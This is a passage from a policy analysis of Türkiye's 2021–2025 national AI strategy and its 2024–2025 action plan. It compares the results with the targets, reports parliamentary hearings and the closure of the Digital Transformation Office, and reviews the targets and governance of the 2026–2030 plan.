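Türkiye had already built a similar system for cyber security. According to Koç in the 2023 TBMM minutes, a presidential circular first set 21 requirements for public bodies. The Office then wrote a detailed guide and an audit guide, and worked with the Standards Institute on training for auditors. By January 2023, 14 companies and institutions were certified to carry out the audits. This precedent makes the AI scheme more credible, but it also shows that the order of the steps matters. The plan does not put the five actions in order, although a seal for legal compliance means little before there is an AI law to comply with, and auditors need tools and guides before they can award it.

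The plan also gives TÜBİTAK too many roles. The council would help develop the Turkish language model, set up the committee that writes standards for such models, build the audit tools and share responsibility for the seal. The Standards Institute offers some independence in certification, but the plan has no rule preventing TÜBİTAK from judging its own products.

### What changed from 2021

Generative AI is the clearest addition to the 2021 strategy. Officials and lawyers presented it as a main theme of the plan, but only six of the 71 actions mention generative AI or large language models directly, and a seventh covers the guide to AI-generated content. Other actions with no close equivalent in the strategy include an AI literacy campaign for young people and work on a policy that would put defence against AI-assisted cyber attacks under a single authority. AGORA's translation omits the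 single authority.

Much of the rest carries over from the 2021 strategy, including the Public Data Space, the Trustworthy AI Seal, the inventory of public AI projects, the project management guide, the laboratories at the Artificial Intelligence Institute and the retraining courses. Some commitments became weaker. Under the strategy, Türkiye was to join the Data Free Flow with Trust initiative, but action 5.4 only calls for following work on it. The strategy also called for adding AI questions to the Official Statistics Programme, whereas action 4.9 updates the programme "if deemed necessary". This second change is unfortunate, since several headline targets lacked reliable statistics.

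A few of the strategy's more distinctive measures have no action in the plan: the regulatory sandbox, the programme for future billion-dollar start-ups, and the talks between employers' and workers' organisations. No action gives Turkish products priority in public procurement, although that was one of the seven headline targets. The government may have finished some of this work, since Civelek said that completed actions did not move into the new plan. It may also have cancelled some of it. The plan does not distinguish between finished and cancelled work.

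The update replaced the list of tasks but kept the strategy and its 2025 targets. Institutions therefore had less than a year and a half to carry out new tasks toward goals that the government had set before ChatGPT was released.

### The form of the published plan

The Turkish text, *Ulusal Yapay Zekâ Stratejisi 2024-2025 Eylem Planı*, is a single table. Each row has a number, a priority, the responsible institution, the related institutions and a sentence describing the action. The plan has no deadlines, budgets or indicators, and none of its actions includes a quantity. For example, scholarship quotas "will be increased", but the plan gives neither the current number nor the new one. The copy that CottGroup distributed ends with action 71 on its fourteenth page and has no annex. AGORA's translation from the official text also ends there, though AGORA warns that its copies may omit footnotes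 and tables.

When an action has a named responsible institution, parliament and the press know whom to ask about it. But 15 actions have more than one, and action 6.4, on pioneering AI projects in government, is assigned to "all relevant institutions", so in practice no particular institution is responsible for it. Some institutions are listed as both responsible and related for the same action, as the trade ministry is for drafting the national regulation.

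The plan also lists one task twice, so it really has 70 actions. Actions 1.9 and 6.15 both require the Vocational Qualifications Authority to prepare occupational standards and qualifications for AI. Their wording is almost identical, but they name different supporting institutions. The repeated task is among the most important for measurement. Civelek told the TBMM commission that the Office still could not reliably count AI jobs because it lacked these standards. Several other actions overlap without being identical. For example, three separately provide for studies of how AI affects occupations and the workforce.

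The Office may have kept schedules and indicators internally, and Civelek's mention of its reports suggests it monitored progress somehow. But outsiders can judge from the published table only whether an institution did something that fits an action's description. A single training course could count as completing several of the actions on skills.

### Reactions

Lawyers mostly treated the plan as a sign of coming regulation and investment. Esin Attorney Partnership's note to clients, *2024-2025 Action Plan on Artificial Intelligence Strategy Published*, presents it as a way to develop the country's AI framework and strengthen its global position. The firm adds that the drafters considered opinions from public bodies, companies and NGOs. Mondaq's summary puts generative AI and Turkish language models first among the plan's aims.

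MPs were more critical of the government's approach. Utku Çakırözer said the state seemed to be the only actor in Türkiye's AI ecosystem, while elsewhere companies led and governments regulated. Türkeş Taş also thought the state's role was too large and wanted more support for private investors. Civelek blamed the Office's slides for this impression and said nearly all of the Office's policies were aimed more at companies than at the state. The action plan partly supports his claim, since companies stand to gain from new computing capacity, data and research funding. But it lists the private sector as a participant in only two actions, the competitions for generative AI applications and the arrangement for global technology companies.

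Özboyacı suggested that four years was too long for a plan in such a fast-moving field. Civelek largely agreed, saying that much of the strategy already looked "primitive" and that the update had fixed only part of the problem. He said the Office would probably extend the strategy by a year before replacing it in 2026 or 2027.

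## What was carried out, and the plan that followed

Yusuf Tancan of the Digital Transformation Office presented the main official figures on results to parliament's AI commission on 4 February 2025, eleven months before the strategy's deadline. He and his colleagues then answered questions.

### Results against the targets

| Target for 2025 | Around 2020 | Latest result | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|
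| AI contributes 5% of GDP | None | No figure | February 2025, TBMM |
| 50,000 people work in AI | None | No reliable count | February 2025, TBMM |
| 1,000 people work in AI in government | None | No figure | February 2025, TBMM |
| 10,000 graduate diplomas in AI | None | No count of diplomas | February 2025, TBMM |
| Top 20 in AI indices | 67th of 172 (Oxford Insights), 41st of 54 (Tortoise) | 53rd of 188, 34th of 83 | 2024 editions, TBMM |
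| 1,000 AI start-ups | 205 | 1,004 | February 2025, TBMM |
| 5,000 academics in AI | 1,218 | 1,326 | February 2025, TBMM |
| 1,000 graduate theses | None | 3,301 theses | February 2025, TBMM |
| 40 projects in the Public AI Ecosystem | None | 5 under way | February 2025, TBMM |
| 50 institutions in the Public Data Space | None | Pilot running | February 2025, TBMM |

Türkiye passed its start-up target early, but by only four companies, so the result depends on what counts as an AI start-up. Tancan did not name the source of the new figure. His colleague Furkan Civelek gave Insider, Intenseye and Cezeri as examples of successful companies and described them as AI-assisted. A count of every company whose product uses some AI will be much higher than a count of companies that develop AI.

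Türkiye was certain to miss its target for academics. Their number needed to quadruple but grew by 108, or 9%, and universities could not have found the other 3,674 in eleven months.

Over the same period, the number of universities with an undergraduate degree in AI rose from four to 25, and the number of graduate programmes rose from 15 to 357. That leaves only three or four academics for each programme. Either the new count includes many programmes in related fields, which the strategy had listed separately, or universities opened programmes much faster than they hired people to teach them. Yunus Emre, an MP, asked whether the state had set aside scholarships to train lecturers for the new programmes. Civelek said AI students had priority in the existing schemes, but he had no numbers and offered to get them from the Council of Higher Education.

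The 3,301 theses are more than three times the target, though Tancan gave no starting year, so the total may include work from before 2021. Since a graduate thesis normally leads to a diploma, these theses probably represent a few thousand diplomas. Reaching 10,000 diplomas would have required very many graduates from programmes without a thesis.

Türkiye climbed 14 places in Oxford Insights' international index and seven in Tortoise Media's, even though both had added countries. It was still 33 places short of the top 20 in the Oxford index and 14 short in the Tortoise index. Some of the rise in the Oxford index probably came just from publishing the strategy.

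Officials had no figures for the two best-known targets. On jobs, Civelek said companies' own counts differed enormously because each company used its own definition. He said social security records could supply exact numbers if official occupational standards appeared within a year or two.

Jülide Sarıeroğlu, an MP, asked how the unfinished actions would affect the target for AI to contribute 5% of GDP. Civelek called 5% a very high share that the government could not reach by making its own offices more productive. He said the intention was to raise productivity in private companies, which would then raise GDP. This makes clear what kind of contribution the target meant, but there was still no method for measuring it. He thought Türkiye could reach the target "perhaps not in 2025" but without much delay, provided it fixed its shortages of computing power and good data. This was little more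 than a hope, since there was no estimate of AI's contribution at the time. Sarıeroğlu also mentioned that TÜBİTAK had presented the same 5% to the commission the day before as a goal for the next ten years.

### The main projects

The Office was running the Public Data Space pilot with TÜİK, the national statistics institute. The pilot probably did not get much further before the strategy ended, since the Ministry of Industry and Technology's plan for 2026–2030, *Türkiye Yapay Zekâ Eylem Planı*, lists piloting data spaces among the priorities for 2026 and 2027.

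Public institutions could get money for AI projects through calls that the Office coordinated with TÜBİTAK. The first call, in 2023, offered 10 million lira per project. It drew 26 applications, of which five became projects. The second, in 2024, offered 15 million lira and drew 16 institutions, which were still preparing their technical requirements in February 2025. If they succeeded at the same rate as the first group, the two calls would produce about eight projects in total, against a target of 40. Even if all 16 succeeded, the total would be 21. The ministry's 2026 plan mentions support for more than 100 AI projects over three years but does not name the programmes, so this figure cannot be compared with the target.

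Medical imaging produced the most concrete results. The Office developed a model that analyses mammograms, and the health ministry's cancer screening centres began using it on 6 February 2024. In tests on data from more than 700,000 people, the model had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 90%, meaning it flags 87 of every 100 women who have cancer and ten of every 100 who do not. If five women in every 1,000 screened have cancer, the model would flag about four of them and roughly 100 healthy women, so a radiologist still has to examine every flagged image. The Office presents the model as support for radiologists, which is consistent with these results. Tancan said it had significantly increased early diagnosis, but he gave no figures. The Office released the model as open source.

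The Office's brain-scan system was in use at three university hospitals by February 2025 and had received a patent decision the previous September.

There was less to report on the Turkish large language model. Tancan said development of such models had begun in Türkiye, but did not name a state-backed model or give a size or release date. The review of achievements that closes the 2026 plan does not list a state-backed model either. The plan instead sets new goals, including industry-specific models and a shared language model for the Turkic languages.

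Computing capacity grew, though many institutions still lacked it. TÜBİTAK operated ARF ACC, the country's most powerful supercomputer, and was setting up a "GPU farm" at the same centre. It also paid for Turkish users' time on MareNostrum. But according to the TBMM minutes, Yasin Hakkı Kocaman of the agriculture ministry told a hearing on 22 April 2025 that not every ministry had the GPUs it needed. His ministry had used a global cloud company's GPUs to map land cover. It accepted this because the satellite images were open data, but it had reservations about sending the state's own data to an outside data centre.

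Kocaman's ministry was already using AI to identify uncultivated farmland from satellite images, so that the land could be leased, and to predict outbreaks of the sunn pest, an insect that damages grain. The pest model had been running for about four years, so it began around the time the strategy appeared, and the strategy probably had little influence on it.

Progress was slower elsewhere in government. The goal was to train 50,000 public employees. The Office had written a curriculum of up to 250 hours and started a pilot for technical staff at the defence ministry in December 2024, while managers took shorter courses through another programme. "We are not in great shape," Civelek said of AI in the public sector, where institutions were only beginning to understand the subject and badly needed specialists.

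### Regulation and certification

Türkiye had no general AI law when Tancan spoke. The industry and trade ministries were still studying what rules modelled on the European Union's AI Act would cost the Turkish economy, and consultations on the structure of a Turkish law would start only after that study. İlayda Süer, a lawyer at the Office, expected this to take some time because officials wanted to keep up without harming the industry by rushing.

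In the meantime, public bodies issued guidance. The data protection authority published recommendations on AI in 2021. In 2024, the Council of Higher Education published an ethics guide on generative AI in research, and the ethics board for public officials set rules for officials' use of AI. The Office had also drafted a circular on trustworthy AI in government, which it expected to become official soon.

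Utku Çakırözer, an MP, asked about the large fines that Italy and other countries had imposed on OpenAI over personal data. Süer replied that a Turkish fine would commit the country to the position that automatically collecting personal data from the internet is unlawful. European regulators disagreed among themselves about this, and she saw some benefit in waiting, because AI companies could continue their work. Waiting disadvantages people whose data the companies collect, since they have no ruling to rely on.

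Türkiye had also not yet signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI. Tancan said the convention had 37 signatories and that Turkish institutions had agreed to sign it. Parliament would then have to approve the convention before it could take effect in Türkiye.

The Trustworthy AI Seal depended on standards, guides and audit tools that were still at an early stage, and Tancan described the resulting system entirely in the future tense. The 2026 plan still lists common test methods and certification standards as work to be done, and a reliable legal framework as a goal. Neither the regulation nor the certification system seems to have been complete when the strategy ended.

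### Who checked the work

The Steering Committee had met only four times. Seven working groups, two more than the strategy had planned, supported it and had 144 members in total. When Mehmet Ali Çelebi, an MP, asked where the members came from, Civelek said that most were from universities and companies but that he did not have the exact numbers.

The ministries progressed at different speeds on their own plans, which the committee was supposed to commission. By February 2025, the health ministry had an AI strategy and the education ministry had a roadmap. The agriculture ministry had only started on a policy document, following meetings chaired by Vice President Cevdet Yılmaz, and expected to finish it in the last quarter of 2025, as the national strategy was ending.

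The Court of Accounts, which audits public bodies for parliament, examined the Office's accounts and legal compliance for 2024. Its report, Sayıştay (2025), found the financial statements reliable in all important respects. The report lists the AI strategy among the documents governing the Office but does not assess whether the Office carried it out.

According to the audit, the Office had 121 employees to cover AI, cyber security, e-government and the rest of the state's digital transformation, and it spent about 708 million lira in 2024. Large parts of its funding were for work other than AI, including 200 million lira for the e-government portal and 180 million for projects in Northern Cyprus. The accounts divide spending into salaries, social security and purchases, so they do not show how much went to AI.

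The Office was exempt from the public procurement law and from the main law on public financial management. The second exemption matters more here because that law requires institutions to have internal controls, which should ensure, among other things, that they work effectively and follow their stated policies. Sayıştay notes that the Office had no such obligation. The Office was allowed to appoint an internal auditor and was still trying to hire one.

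Parliament's inquiry came closest to a public check on results. Its formal purpose was to recommend future steps and legislation, but MPs used the hearings to ask about the targets. Their questions exposed several weak points:

- **International cooperation:** Emre said the Office's list of bilateral partnerships was very thin. The American entry, for example, seemed to be one person's place on a general visitor programme. Şeyma Özcan, the Office's head of international relations, agreed with him. She said most cooperation took place in larger groups because countries did not yet agree on basic principles.
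- **Moves to private companies:** Çakırözer asked whether the Office's managers should be free to join companies in the sector it served. Ali Taha Koç, its previous head, had become chief executive of the telecoms company Turkcell. Tancan said no rule prevented this and that people with experience of both sides improved the work. Fatih Dönmez, the commission's chair, saw no conflict of interest because the Office did not regulate telecoms.
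- **Democracy and rights:** Emre wanted the inquiry to examine AI's effects on democracy and the rule of law as well as on the economy. Dönmez said the commission would devote a session to such questions.

The inquiry was limited by the information it received. Officials promised to send figures on scholarships and the working groups later, but they had none on jobs and GDP. The April hearing also covered the labour market, and the state employment agency, İŞKUR, presented its own research on the effects of AI.

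### The end of the Digital Transformation Office

Presidential Decree 183 closed the Office before its strategy ended. Sayıştay dates the decree to 28 March 2024, in issue 32855 of the Official Gazette. The year must be a mistake for 2025, since the Office was still answering questions in parliament in February 2025. The issue number confirms this. The circular that launched the strategy appeared in issue 31574 on 20 August 2021, and the Gazette could not have published another 1,281 numbered issues in the 951 days to March 2024.

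The Office closed about seven weeks after Tancan's presentation, leaving the strategy without the body that had co-written and coordinated it for its last nine months. Part of the Office had already left by then. Tancan told MPs that the new Cybersecurity Directorate had grown out of one of the Office's units.

In December 2025, another presidential decree divided responsibility for AI between the ministry and the Cybersecurity Directorate. The ministry's National Technology directorate became the General Directorate of National Technology and Artificial Intelligence, while the Cybersecurity Directorate has a General Directorate of Public AI for the use of AI in government. The division is much like the old one between the ministry and the Office, except that a security agency now handles AI in public services. That agency may be more careful with data but less willing to share them.

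### The 2026–2030 plan

The government unveiled the new plan in June 2026 and adopted it in August, about eight months after the strategy's period ended. The ministry held workshops with nearly 500 professionals and received more than 2,200 usable proposals from the public. It also drew on the 2021 strategy, the 2024–2025 action plan and the parliamentary commission's report.

The plan has 16 actions, compared with 71 in its predecessor. They fall under four headings, which translate roughly as "notice", "benefit", "produce" and "govern". Many of the new actions are large programmes, so the plan is not necessarily smaller. The table compares the plan's main targets with those for 2025.

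| Subject | Strategy, for 2025 | New plan, for 2026–2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | 5% of GDP | More than 1 trillion lira of economic value |
| People | 50,000 AI jobs and 10,000 graduate diplomas | 10,000 advanced specialists and 100,000 professionals trained to apply AI |
| Computing | 200 organisations with shared access | 1 gigawatt of data centres and 10 million GPU-hours a year |
| Investment | 15% of research spending on AI | 10 billion dollars of private investment |
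| Start-ups | 1,000 companies | Growth funding for at least 20 |
| Supervised trials | 20 start-ups in a sandbox | Sandboxes in at least five sectors |
| World ranking | Top 20 | None among the main targets |

The plan that followed credits the 2021–2025 strategy and its 2024–2025 action plan with building strong institutional experience. Its closing review lists achievements such as AI lessons in schools, data protection guides and better computing infrastructure. The review does not compare any of these with the targets set in 2021, and it gives no figure for AI's share of GDP or for AI employment.

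The new economic goal is smaller than the old one and no better defined. The old goal of five per cent of GDP would have been about 80 billion dollars in 2025, or roughly 3.2 trillion lira at that year's average exchange rate. The new goal is about a third of that, and it appears to cover the whole plan rather than a single year. The Ministry of Industry and Technology does not explain in its summary what counts as "economic value".

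The two computing targets differ greatly in scale. The "GPU for Everyone" programme would offer researchers, start-ups, small companies and public bodies 10 million GPU-hours, equal to about 1,140 GPUs running nonstop for a year. Data centres with a gigawatt of capacity could run several hundred thousand GPUs, nearly all of which would presumably serve commercial customers. The private investment target works out at 10 dollars per watt, which might pay for buildings, power and cooling but probably not the chips.

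The new plan brings back the regulatory sandbox, which was missing from the 2024 list, along with data spaces, retraining and the TechVisa for foreign specialists. The government is also to be the first customer for Turkish AI products, which revives the 2021 aim of favouring them in procurement. Two new funds, of 10 billion and 15 billion lira, would support research and growing companies.

The plan's most useful change for workers is setting goals for what happens after retraining. The ministry intends to publish a map of the occupations that AI is likely to replace within a year, and to assess at least a million workers by 2030. At least 60% of those it refers for help should move into a new or improved role or gain a further qualification. The last option makes the goal easier to reach, because workers can count toward it without getting a new or better job.

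The training targets are ambitious, because the ministry wants to train the 10,000 specialists and the 100,000 professionals by the end of 2027. It also wants at least 70% of the specialists to work in AI jobs or on AI products afterwards. To measure that share, it will need a definition of an AI job, which the Office still lacked in 2025.

The president will chair a new National AI Board, which replaces a committee under the vice president, and the ministry will be its secretariat. A programme office in the ministry will monitor the work, with the Cybersecurity Directorate also taking part. The ministry will therefore still collect the information on its own performance, but the plan provides for more public scrutiny than the strategy did, because an online portal will show each action's responsible institution, timetable, budget, spending and indicators, with a green, yellow or red status.

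Every action is also supposed to have a starting value, yearly targets and a named data source, which most of the 2021 headline targets lacked. The ministry had not yet defined these when it published the plan. It is due to release its first public progress report within 12 months of the plan's publication, and should use it to explain missed targets as well as completed work. Each yearly report is to include an independent assessment, with contributions from universities or international organisations.
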